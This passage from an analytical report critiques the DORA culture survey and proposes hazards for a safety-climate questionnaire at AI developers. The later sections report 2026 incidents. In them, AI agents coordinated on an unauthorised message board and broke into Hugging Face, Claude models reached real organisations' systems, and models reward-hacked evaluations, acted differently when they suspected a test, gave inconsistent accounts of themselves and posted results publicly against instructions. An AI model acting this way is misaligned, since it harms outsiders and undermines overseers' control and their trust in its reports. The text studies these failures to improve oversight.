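Westrum acknowledged that his typology had rarely been tested systematically, although there were many case studies. The best test he could find was Amy Edmondson's comparison of nursing supervision in eight hospital departments, which was not designed to test his typology. Departments with open supervisors reported far more errors than those with hierarchical ones, and the highest and lowest rates differed about tenfold. Westrum called these numbers only suggestive, because an open department may report a larger share of the errors it makes. The evidence linking culture to patients' survival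 was weaker still, and he wrote that "if culture makes a difference, it should not be so hard to detect." A 1986 study found lower mortality in intensive care units where staff cooperated well, but a follow-up did not confirm it.

Westrum also concedes that good information flow helps an organisation achieve whatever goals it has, and that safety may not be the most important of them. This matters for measuring safety because a team could be thoroughly generative in pursuit of an early release date.

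### From a typology to six statements

Westrum worked from cases and did not give his readers a questionnaire. He even complained that unless people could easily place their own organisation on a few clear dimensions, culture would become "an arcane matter that can only be measured by questionnaire". DORA's researchers wanted to compare thousands of organisations, so they wrote statements describing the generative column and asked people how far they agreed. DORA publishes six:

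1. On my team, information is actively sought.
2. Messengers are not punished when they deliver news of failures or other bad news.
3. On my team, responsibilities are shared.
4. On my team, cross-functional collaboration is encouraged and rewarded.
5. On my team, failures are treated primarily as opportunities to improve the system.
6. On my team, new ideas are welcomed.

Respondents rate each of the six statements from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"), with 4 meaning "neither agree nor disagree". DORA advises showing the statements together, without a title or labels, presumably so that the word "culture" doesn't influence the answers. It averages the six ratings because it treats them as signs of a single underlying quality that can't be observed directly.

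DORA describes the measure as statistically sound and lets users adapt the items to their setting. It recommends only minor changes, "in order to preserve the statistical properties", because the evidence for any scale was gathered using its original wording.

Averaging can hide a low answer to a single statement. Suppose a respondent answers 6 to everything except the statement about messengers, which gets a 2. The average is 5.3, well on the positive side of the scale, even though the workplace punishes people for bad news. That one answer may matter more to a safety manager than the other five.

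The statements also don't follow the typology exactly. Generative organisations train their messengers, but the second statement covers only whether messengers escape punishment. In a bureaucratic organisation, where managers ignore bad news without punishing anyone for it, staff could truthfully give this statement a 7. "Information is actively sought" expresses Westrum's general idea but has no row in the table, and the statements cover cooperation only as collaboration between different functions. Because every statement describes the generative ideal, a low score also doesn't show whether an organisation is pathological or bureaucratic. Forsgren and Humble, two of the researchers who built the measure, once used the answers to place people along Westrum's spectrum. In a conference talk, they put about a third of what they called their population in pathological cultures and about 55%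 in bureaucratic ones, leaving roughly one in eight in generative cultures.

DORA also has more than one official wording. Its *Survey Questions* for the Core Model, a summary of its most durable findings, puts the same six statements after the words "In my organization". The wording matters because a respondent who works in an open team inside a secretive company may answer the two versions quite differently. Westrum worried that an isolated generative unit in this situation might become a "Cinderella" that the rest of the organisation resents, and reported that this had happened to a successful naval laboratory he studied.

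### What DORA counts as performance

Most earlier attempts to measure software teams counted their output. Some companies counted lines of code, which rewards programmers for writing a thousand lines where ten would do. In *Accelerate* (2018), Forsgren, Humble and Kim wanted to measure results that developers and operations staff could only improve together, and they chose four measures. Two concern speed: how long a finished change takes to reach users and how often the team releases changes. The other two concern stability: how long the team takes to restore service after an incident and what percentage of changes cause trouble.

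Cluster analysis then sorted the respondents into groups with similar answers. It produced three groups from the 2017 data, and the table gives the typical answers of the best and worst.

| Measure | What respondents report | High performers | Low performers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time | Time from committing code to running it in the live system | Under an hour | One week to one month |
| Deployment frequency | How often the organisation releases code for the respondent's main application | Several times a day, on demand | Between once a week and once a month |
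| Recovery time | Time to restore service after an incident | Under an hour | One day to one week |
| Change failure rate | Share of changes that degrade the service or need repair | 0–15% | 31–45% |

Forsgren and colleagues report that high performers had lead times 440 times faster than low performers, recovered 170 times faster and had a fifth of the change failure rate. These figures are less precise than they sound, because respondents chose from ranges of time such as "less than one hour", which covers both 2 minutes and 55 minutes. The method of sorting teams into groups is also designed to make the groups as different as possible, so a large gap between best and worst is partly a product of the method. The multiples compare fast teams with slow ones and do not measure the effect of culture.

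The book's best-known result, also based on these four measures, is that teams do not have to choose between speed and stability. In most years, the groups that did better on one also did better on the other. In 2016, however, medium performers had a higher change failure rate (31–45%) than low performers (16–30%). Forsgren and colleagues suggest that the medium group may have been rebuilding old systems, but say they can't confirm this from their data.

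None of the four measures is quite the same as service reliability, meaning how dependably a running service works for its users. A service can fail because of a power cut or a rush of customers, even when nobody has changed the code. The change failure rate is also only a proportion, while the hours of outage users experience depend on the number of changes and the recovery time as well. If a team makes 1,000 changes a year, 5% of them fail, and it restores service in half an hour each time, its users lose 25 hours a year. If another team makes only 20 changes, 40% of them fail, and it needs two days to recover each time, it has 8 failures instead of 50, but its users lose 16 days.

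DORA later added service reliability as a separate measure and included it in the second version of the Core Model, published in July 2024. The Core questions ask respondents to agree or disagree with nine statements. One of them, "Our services consistently meet reliability targets", is about results. Most of the others are about whether the team manages reliability well, for instance by setting clear targets, rehearsing for incidents and revising its targets based on evidence. A score built from these statements therefore reflects good habits as much as dependable service. Even the answer about results depends on how ambitious the team's own targets are, since low targets are easier to meet.

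The delivery measures have changed as well. Respondents now also estimate what share of recent deployments were unplanned repairs for a bug that users had noticed. In DORA's *Survey Questions* for its 2025 report, recovery time has moved from stability to throughput, DORA's word for speed, and "instability" now consists of the change failure rate and unplanned repairs. Findings about "software delivery performance" from 2017 and 2025 therefore concern different quantities.

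### What the surveys found, from 2014 to 2026

Forsgren and colleagues base *Accelerate* on four annual surveys, from 2014 to 2017, with more than 23,000 responses from over 2,000 organisations. In the first year they replaced most of the old yes-or-no questions with scales of agreement, so that respondents could report a culture as fairly open instead of only open or closed. From Westrum's theory, they expected a generative culture to go with better software delivery and better organisational performance. They tested this with regression, which estimates how one quantity varies with another, and the data supported both expectations. Respondents rated organisational performance by comparing their organisation's profitability, market share and productivity with its goals.

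*Westrum's Organizational Model in Tech Orgs*, from the book's publisher, IT Revolution, summarises a later paper in which Westrum explains why culture might have this effect. People in generative organisations trust one another more and so collaborate better. They put the mission ahead of personal and departmental quarrels, and rank matters less. The explanation fits software well, because a junior engineer who notices a fault just before a release can prevent a failure only if they speak up and someone senior listens.

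In 2019 DORA similarly reported that psychological safety was related to delivery performance, organisational performance and productivity. DORA also cites a two-year Google study which found that high-performing teams need trust, psychological safety, meaningful work and clarity. The Google study is useful support from a separate project, although it did not test the six statements.

The 2022 survey focused more on security, after attacks such as the one on the software company SolarWinds. One of the main findings in DORA (2022) is that "high-trust, low-blame cultures lead to better organizational performance". Another, more important for safety, is that fast, stable delivery benefited organisations only when service reliability was high. Controls against tampering with the software supply chain also improved delivery, but only in teams that already practised continuous integration, the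 habit of merging and testing everyone's code frequently. DORA's summary gives the direction of these relationships but no coefficients, and its page on culture gives no coefficients either, so a manager can't tell from them how much lower a failure rate to expect from a team that scores one point higher.

Several results that year broke with earlier trends. DORA added a section called "Surprises" to the report, in which it says that the breaks may reflect real changes in the industry or may be artefacts of sampling and analysis, and that it cannot know which. The number of performance groups has also varied, with three before 2018, four from 2018 to 2021, three in 2022 and four in the next two reports.

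In 2022, DORA's researchers fitted one large statistical model. For 2023 they built several smaller ones around particular hypotheses, because each variable added to a large model can make the other relationships harder to interpret. They also began to consider whether an effect was big enough to matter. With about 3,000 respondents, even a tiny effect can be statistically significant, so they might set aside anything smaller than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. Generative culture remained in DORA's Core Model in 2024. DORA adds a finding to that model only after studying it at least twice, but says that intuition partly guides the final choice.

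DORA was still using the six statements at the start of 2025. They appear in the *Survey Questions* for its report on generative AI in software development, which came out in March and built on findings from 2024 (Harvey, 2025, *DORA 2025*).

The next report, *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025), used answers from nearly 5,000 technology professionals and more than 100 hours of qualitative data. The survey ran from 13 June to 21 July (Google, *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development*, 2025). The published list of questions used in the analysis contains none of the six culture statements. It instead has a group headed "Learning culture", which covers whether the team's goals are clear, how often the team analyses its performance and whether a poor result changes its plans. One question, on whether the team encourages people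 to be curious and ask questions, is close to Westrum's concerns, but none covers what happens to the person who brings bad news. DORA may have put the six statements to respondents and left the answers out of the analysis. Either way, the 2025 report can't be used to confirm or overturn the old finding.

AI-assisted coding gives good reason to retest the link between culture and delivery performance. DeBellis and colleagues conclude that AI magnifies the strengths of high-performing organisations and the dysfunctions of struggling ones. Harvey adds that AI improves throughput but often reduces stability. If so, throughput and stability, the two halves of delivery performance, have begun to diverge after moving together in the data behind *Accelerate*. A culture associated with better delivery overall might then be associated with more speed, fewer failures or both, and an overall score would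 not show which.

DORA has since published a list of seven capabilities that increase the benefit of AI. @IT's *AI支援開発で「伸びるチーム」「崩れるチーム」を分ける7つの能力、Googleが分析* (2026), an article on a Japanese technology news site, lists them as a clear policy on AI, healthy data, internal data that AI tools can reach, strong version control, small batches of work, a focus on users and a good internal platform. Google's *How are developers using AI?* (2025) describes the seven as a blend of technical and cultural factors, but generative culture is not among them. Its absence doesn't prove that culture stopped mattering, because the analysis may not have included it.

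In June 2026 Google released the main findings of a DORA report on the financial return from AI-assisted development. According to @IT's *「生成AIは失敗だった？」 コーディング／開発現場で生産性が下がる3つの理由* (2026), the report concludes that productivity often dips at first, and that long-term success depends on building the organisation and culture that AI needs. This is advice about investment, and the article describes no new test of the six statements. At the end of 2025, DORA (2025) told readers to wait for a 2026 survey, but searches in early October 2026 found no annual report based on one.

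### Who answers, and what they are asked to judge

DORA does not draw a random sample. For the surveys behind *Accelerate*, the researchers used snowball sampling, which meant emailing their mailing lists, posting on social media and asking readers to invite friends and colleagues. They especially sought people who already knew about DevOps. In one of the book's forewords, the software engineer Martin Fowler wonders how well such respondents represent the industry, though he broadly admires the research. Forsgren and colleagues defend the method as appropriate for their project. A random sample would need a complete list of the world's software professionals, which nobody has.

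This kind of sampling makes it risky to say what share of companies is generative. Its effect on the relationship between culture and performance is harder to judge. Many people on those mailing lists will have read earlier DORA reports and know that good culture is supposed to go with good delivery. A respondent who is proud of one may unintentionally overestimate the other. Including organisations of many sizes, from fewer than five employees to more than 10,000, does not correct this.

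Using one person's answers to measure both culture and performance is a more serious weakness, because the respondent's mood can affect both. The laboratory surveys share this weakness. DORA argues that culture is a matter of perception, so surveys are the best way to measure it. That is a fair defence of the culture score but not of the failure rate, which a company can count from its own records. Forsgren and colleagues also argue that surveys are the best way to collect data quickly from thousands of organisations, and point out that earlier researchers had validated their scale for organisational performance and found it highly correlated with return on investment.

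The answer to each delivery question is a length of time, a frequency or a percentage, and a respondent's mood probably affects such an answer less than it affects a rating of the team as "good". But respondents still have to know the answer. Forsgren and colleagues cite a report by the research firm Forrester which found that executives overestimate their organisation's progress compared with the people doing the work. If estimates vary with seniority, the results will depend partly on how senior the respondents are.

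Honesty about failures could bias the results in the opposite direction. Edmondson found that the more open hospital departments reported more errors. Software teams with an open culture may likewise notice and admit more failed changes, while people in a fearful team may not hear about all of theirs. If so, the surveys would understate the benefit of a good culture. It is impossible to tell from the answers alone which of these biases is larger.

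### What "predicts" means

DORA regularly writes that culture "predicts" performance, but the studies in *Accelerate* did not measure culture first and performance later. They are cross-sectional, so each respondent answers every question at one time. Forsgren and colleagues use "predicts" in a technical sense, to mean that they took a hypothesis from an established theory and tested whether the data fit it. This guards against searching hundreds of variables for a chance correlation. They say they did no forecasting or causal analysis because they lacked the data for either.

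The book's language is looser elsewhere. Readers may interpret the arrows in its diagrams as "drives", "predicts", "affects" or "impacts", and a consultant quoted in the opening pages praises the authors for proving a causal link. People who skip the methods chapter could easily believe that the findings came from an experiment.

Reliability may also influence culture. A team whose releases rarely fail has little bad news to deliver and few occasions for blame, so its members can sincerely report that nobody is punished for delivering bad news. After a year of outages, the same team might answer less favorably. DORA surveys a different, though probably overlapping, set of respondents each year, so its annual comparisons do not track whether culture or reliability changed first in particular teams.

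Technical practices could also produce the whole correlation between culture and delivery. DORA says that organisations change their culture by changing how people work, and Forsgren and colleagues report that practices such as automated testing improve both culture and delivery. If good practices correlate at 0.5 with each, and culture has no effect of its own, culture and delivery will still correlate at 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. The same arithmetic applies if the common cause is the respondent's good mood.

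Researchers can reduce this problem by measuring the shared causes and including them in the regression. DORA's team tries to identify these factors, such as the size of the organisation, before each survey. But they can only adjust for factors they think of and measure well, and a survey meant to take ten or fifteen minutes has limited room for questions. Money, experienced engineers and patient managers could each improve both culture and delivery.

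### Access to the data, and independent checks

For several years outsiders had no good way to assess the research. Fowler writes that the annual reports gave results without explaining the methods, which "greatly undermined their credibility", and that he and others persuaded the researchers to describe them in *Accelerate*. Some of the research was also available in academic form, as Forsgren (2016) lists two conference papers from that year on the delivery measures and their relation to organisational performance.

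DORA now publishes its questions and methods under a Creative Commons licence that lets others reuse them. It doesn't share the raw data, to protect the privacy of the people and organisations that took part. This is reasonable, since a few details about company size, country and job title could identify someone. But without the data, outsiders can't repeat the analysis, try a different set of common causes or check whether the six statements still measure the same thing. A table of correlations between the questions would allow some of those checks without identifying anyone.

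DORA says that organisations around the world have used its questions in internal studies that validate and extend its findings. It doesn't name any of them on that page, and companies have more reason to publicise a study that supported DORA's findings than one that didn't. Fowler said in 2018 that he would have more confidence once other teams had confirmed the reasoning using different approaches. He counted Google's research on its own teams as a start.

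Some companies can measure software delivery from system records instead of surveys. CircleCI (2026), whose product automatically builds and tests code, analysed nearly 28 million runs at more than 22,000 organisations from 28 days in September 2025. Average activity had grown by 59% in a year. The median team's had grown by only 4%, while the busiest 5% of teams had gone from 6.8 runs a day to 13.4. Such records avoid the flattering estimates and faulty memories that can distort survey answers. However, these records cover only one vendor's customers, and a run of the build process is not the same as a release to users. They also don't measure culture, such as whether people feel free to report a mistake.

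### Does culture improve service reliability?

DORA's culture page claims that a generative culture predicts software delivery performance and organisational performance, which is narrower than the claim people often repeat. Service reliability is separate from both, and the main findings of the 2022 report relate it to the benefits of delivery, not to culture. Anyone who concludes that culture improves service reliability is relying on the two stability measures within delivery performance. But a team can raise its overall delivery score by releasing more often while its failure rate stays the same. This matters more if speed and stability, which used to rise together, are now diverging because of AI tools.

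The association between the two sets of answers is fairly well supported. It appeared in large surveys over several years and follows from a theory that Westrum developed for other industries. Research at Google points in the same direction. Respondents were reporting hours and percentages, so their moods and generous estimates are unlikely to explain all of the association.

The evidence for cause and effect is much weaker. It consists of a plausible mechanism, case histories such as the hospital's, and correlations that better engineering practices or a run of successful releases could also produce. A stronger test would compare culture scores with the failures a company's systems record over the following months. An AI developer is well placed to run this test because it has many software teams and logs nearly everything they release. Until somebody does, it is only a guess that raising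 a team's culture score from 4 to 6 will make its service fail less often.

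## Listing the hazards the questionnaire has to cover

A questionnaire can miss a hazard without its results showing the gap. Cronbach's alpha can be just as high when a questionnaire has no questions about contractors. A designer who starts with questions from older surveys will therefore tend to cover only the hazards they covered. The laboratory surveys include questions about protective equipment because researchers had been injured without it, and the six DORA statements don't mention any hazards.

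Listing the hazards first is safer. The designer can then check whether each old question addresses a listed hazard, and write new questions for any hazards the old ones don't cover.

The seven entries below are a proposal that nobody has tested. They draw mainly on incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside investigators described in the second half of 2026. Some are hazards in the ordinary sense, while others, such as competition and secrecy, are conditions that make a hazard harder to notice or act on. Most of the evidence comes from two companies writing about themselves, and most of the incidents happened in cybersecurity evaluations. Companies that have published nothing may have had just as many incidents.

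### Harm falls on outsiders

A chemist who skips a precaution usually risks being injured, but an engineer who misconfigures a test of an AI model isn't hurt by the mistake and may never learn that it affected anyone.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. An outside contractor, Irregular, had built the test environments. In its instructions, Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the models with access, which neither company knew.

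The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic began looking for such cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident of its own, and had found all three by the next day. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the incidents. Anthropic published its account on 30 July.

No injured colleague or angry victim had reported the incidents in those three months. A follow-up letter to Anthropic from the office of US Representative Casar complains that nothing in the company's reply suggests its own systems would ever have caught them. This is an inference, but later events support it. In August, while gathering records for outside investigators, Anthropic found test records that its first search had missed. They led to a fourth incident, which had happened in January, about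 seven months earlier.

OpenAI's case is similar. On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, announced that someone had broken into its systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. It didn't find evidence that its own agents might be responsible until 20 July.

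Staff at an AI developer therefore can't infer much from knowing of no harm. In the university surveys, nearly everyone felt safe however risky their work was, even though, unlike AI staff, they could judge from their own cuts and burns.

### Models act during training and testing

Many companies concentrate their checks on release, because ordinary software can do little harm to strangers before then. An agent can do harm earlier, as in the Hugging Face incident, where the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

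Readers can reconstruct what staff knew and when from the technical report and a shorter summary, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to a cybersecurity evaluation; on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
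| 5 July | Staff opened a security incident after an internal service failed |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resumed |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 19 July | A new alert came in, and staff began to stop the evaluation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected the two incidents and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its involvement publicly |

The people who led the response on 5 July did not know about the message board or did not understand what it meant, although a team in the same company had seen it in use about six weeks earlier. It is unclear whether that team reported what it saw and nobody acted, or saw no reason to report it. The difference matters to a survey designer because failing to listen to a report is a different problem from failing to recognise a warning.

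These dates come from OpenAI alone. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), their remit covered what the agents did, mostly between 7 and 13 July, but not the earlier events in training or OpenAI's own investigation.

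OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags misconduct. It used this software on many training runs and on most internal use of coding agents, but not on these evaluations. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It now requires such monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in an evaluation or in reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training.

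OpenAI now also expects on-call staff to pause the activity after the most serious alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. The company is also writing clearer rules on who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar gap. A company-wide security drive that began in April covered computing clusters, access to model weights and internal agents, but the company concedes that the drive missed evaluations, and "third-party evaluations above all". Anthropic had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside testers to verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, to state which systems the model may access and to monitor runs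 as they happen.

### Good test results can mislead

A model can earn a good score without doing what the test was meant to measure, which researchers call reward hacking. METR concluded that the agents in the Hugging Face incident were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Many had tasks that could not be solved. OpenAI later identified 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks that none of its models had ever answered correctly. These made up 22% of all the tasks but 93% of those the agents discussed on the message board. A faulty test can therefore provoke bad behaviour as well as produce a wrong score. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to confirm that each task has a solution.

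The same problem affects training, where a model that gets rewarded for cheating learns to cheat. By spring 2026 Anthropic was creating training tasks faster than it could vet them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks. Automated monitors had already caught some of the flawed environments, but human reviewers, the kind of people a staff survey would reach, had dismissed the warnings as false alarms.

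A model may also behave differently if it thinks it is being tested. In the most worrying of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 treated the real internet as a simulation, at least in its written reasoning. When Anthropic simulated that situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. The newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is rightly cautious about what the 30% implies for real systems. Nothing in its audits before release had suggested misbehaviour this severe.

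OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports the same experience with a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model did things that OpenAI had not anticipated in its existing evaluations. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring and then restored access to a limited group. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can cover every behaviour. OpenAI published the post on 20 July, the same day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in, so a company can evidently learn this lesson about one model and still miss a problem with another.

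### Companies decide on releases under competition

Few companies will say publicly that they released a model too early because a rival was close behind. The available evidence is mostly about competitive pressure in general and seldom shows how it affected a particular decision.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR, which was examining the company's internal data at the time, found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, possibly in the largest such sale ever. Amodei may still be sincere, since a company can want everyone to slow down and be unwilling to do so alone. But Anthropic's staff were hearing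 a call for restraint while the company was speeding up.

Commercial pressure can also affect how a company judges its own safety limits. A second METR document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to KSL, METR also thought the public version of the risk report understated how much development had sped up. Reasonable people can disagree about such a threshold, and the review doesn't prove that money influenced the company's judgement. An employee who reported that the threshold had been reached would still have been giving the company inconvenient news.

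However, competition evidently doesn't always keep developers from pausing work for safety or security. During its security drive, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused work on most new features. After the July incidents, it suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to deploy and kept its largest planned run on hold, which it says caused significant cost and delay. But OpenAI's pause and Anthropic's suspension of training environments both came after public embarrassment.

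Most employees never attend the meeting where managers decide on a release. They may feel the pressure through a review queue that keeps growing, as Anthropic's did in the spring, without any manager telling them to cut corners.

### Security restricts what people may know

Westrum's ideal organisation gets information to whoever needs it. An AI developer has good reasons to keep some information from most of its staff, because stolen weights or a detailed account of a security flaw could help an attacker. Anthropic's security drive reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. OpenAI locked away the weights of the model behind the Hugging Face incident. Both steps fit Westrum's ideal as long as people who need the information can still get it.

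Even outsiders with unusual access find it hard to tell a necessary restriction from a convenient one. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that the redactions existed.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, gives two reasons for the redactions. He says the details are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Both reasons may well be sincere, but they justify withholding the same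 facts, so a reader can't tell how much was withheld for safety.

OpenAI had similar rights over METR's report on the Hugging Face incident. It limited METR to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, citing intellectual property. But METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions apart from the redactions noted in the text.

Inside a company, the danger is that someone notices a problem in restricted work and can't find anyone with permission to hear about it. For its investigation of the four Claude incidents, Anthropic agreed to let its employees share confidential information with METR. The agreement initially runs for only eight weeks, so it can't replace a permanent channel. Secrecy also doesn't explain every failure to pass on information. For example, nothing published suggests that it kept OpenAI's incident leaders from learning about the message board.

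### Agents do much of the work and answer no survey

A safety climate survey assumes that its respondents do the work. This is becoming less true at frontier AI developers. According to Anthropic's August risk report, as summarised in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's production systems. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that human researchers remain in control of the research, but also signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more.

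The same article reports that, in informal Slack polls and interviews, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR estimated that the company's benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Both estimates could be right, because the first concerns individual output and the second concerns the progress of the company's models. But anyone who had only the staff estimates could easily have overestimated how much the company's progress had sped up.

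A staff survey would leave out the many agents involved in the Hugging Face incident. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Others recognised that the activity was wrong and refused to take part, which is the kind of disagreement a climate survey tries to detect among people.

Questioning the agents would not fill this gap. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 about its conduct, the answers were inconsistent. The model was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its reply. Human respondents can be more candid in private too, but researchers have decades of experience interpreting people's questionnaire answers and almost none interpreting models' answers.

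People increasingly learn what agents did from other agents. METR's investigators had AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", do much of the analysis of about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for further incidents and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged, which were too many for a human team to read. A survey can ask the people who supervise agents how closely they look at the agents' work and whether they have time to.

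### Some failures cannot be undone

Software teams get used to reversing their mistakes, and DORA measures how long a team takes to restore service. AI developers can reverse some mistakes too. In February, Anthropic saw signs of reward hacking in a training run for Claude Mythos Preview, discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier version of the model.

Information that has left the company, by contrast, is hard to recall. In one of OpenAI's internal evaluations, the long-running model found a better way to train a small language model. It was told to post the result only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but it also posted the result on a public website. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other people had already read it, and six later record-setting entries in the same public competition cite it. The leak did no obvious damage because it contained a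 useful technique, but dangerous information would have been just as hard to recall.

In the incident that worries Anthropic most, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems during the hour or so it was online. A victim can replace stolen passwords, as Hugging Face did with some of its own, but can't undo the exposure of private data or recover every copy of stolen model weights.

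A laboratory explosion is also irreversible, but it mostly affects the people in the room. At an AI developer, the important step is often a small administrative one, such as granting internet access or publishing a file. An employee who performs such steps every week may stop noticing which ones cannot be undone.

### How much of this is new?

Much of what went wrong in these incidents would be familiar to any experienced software team. A misunderstanding between two companies left a test environment connected to the internet. Staff explained away an alert. A monitoring tool did not cover the systems where it was needed. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasizes missed warnings and weak governance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that OpenAI failed to act on several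 warning signs.

The clearest example is an ordinary failure with no misbehaving agent, in which someone forgot to switch on a safeguard. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon were not running on the contractors' conversations.

Anthropic at first took a similar view of its July incidents, calling them closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (the effort to make models behave as their developers intend). It withdrew that judgement after closer study, concluding that the models had played down evidence that their targets were real and had recklessly pursued their tasks. It still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as planned.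 Both explanations can be true, since an ordinary mistake gave the models internet access, which they then misused.

The ordinary explanation is more useful for a questionnaire, because an engineer can report whether anyone checked the network settings before a test, but not whether a model's reasoning is biased. A large share of the items should therefore cover everyday matters such as checks, alerts, handovers to contractors and the authority to stop a run.

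Existing software questionnaires would still not be enough. A misconfigured server may sit untouched for months, but in Anthropic's tests a model instructed to break into something had the open connection available, in runs lasting about 10 to 34 hours. OpenAI also found that its agents' behaviour didn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, so even staff who feel free to speak up may not know whom to tell about it.

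Employees can observe only part of each hazard, and often only those in particular jobs can observe that part. Anyone else would be guessing, so the table also suggests whom to ask.

| Hazard | What an employee could observe | Who could observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm falls on outsiders | Whether the company looks for effects beyond its own systems and tells staff what it finds | Security and evaluation staff |
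| Models act during training and testing | Whether someone checks the test environment before a run, and whether staff can stop a run while an alert is still unclear | Engineers who run training and evaluations, on-call staff |
| Good test results can mislead | Whether colleagues question surprisingly good scores and give reasons for dismissing a warning | Evaluators, people who build or review training tasks |
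| Companies decide on releases under competition | Whether a launch date moves when a safety check is unfinished | Reviewers, staff who prepare releases |
| Security restricts what people may know | Whether someone worried about restricted work can find a person with permission to hear the concern | Staff on restricted projects and those who work beside them |
| Agents do much of the work and answer no survey | How much of an agent's work a person examines before it takes effect | Anyone who supervises agents |
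| Some failures cannot be undone | Whether a second person must approve a step that nobody can reverse | Staff who control weights, internet access or public accounts |

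## Choosing and rewording the university laboratory questions

After listing the hazards, the designer has to decide how many to name in the questionnaire. The item "Equipment in my lab is checked to make sure it is free of faults" is general. Adding a list of centrifuges and fume hoods would make it context-specific.

The argument for specific items is that respondents have to guess less about what they mean. Someone asked whether colleagues "follow safety procedures" has to guess which procedures count. At an AI developer, "safety" is also ambiguous, because it can mean research on how models behave, filters on their output, or building safety, such as fire exits. But specific items take longer to write and go out of date sooner, and companies in different industries can't compare their scores on them.

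### The same nine items, with and without examples

Keiser and Payne (2017; in print 2018) ran the most careful test of whether naming hazards improves an item, reported in *Safety Climate Measurement*. They emailed everyone at a large public university in the southern United States and invited those who worked in a research laboratory to take an online survey. They received 746 usable responses, about two-thirds of them from students and only 23 from principal investigators.

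Every respondent rated nine items on topics such as training, equipment and the commitment of the person in charge. They rated each item twice, once in its general form and once with examples from their own type of laboratory added. Keiser and Payne varied which version came first, and the order made no difference to the scores. They wrote separate examples for five types of laboratory: animal biological, biological, chemical, mechanical or electrical, and a combined type for research on human subjects and research on computers. They took the examples from a safety handbook, university manuals and inspection checklists, then toured such laboratories and interviewed the people who ran them.

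Respondents also rated their safety knowledge, their compliance with the rules and their participation in voluntary safety activities. They reported how many injuries, incidents and near misses they had experienced in the previous 12 months. Because the same people answered both versions, and the versions differed only in the examples, differences in the answers are much easier to attribute to the examples than they would be with two separately written questionnaires.

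In four of the five laboratory types, the examples did not significantly improve any of the correlations, and in biological laboratories the correlation with compliance fell from 0.61 to 0.52. With these four types combined, the version with examples explained at most 2% more of the variation in any outcome than the general items alone.

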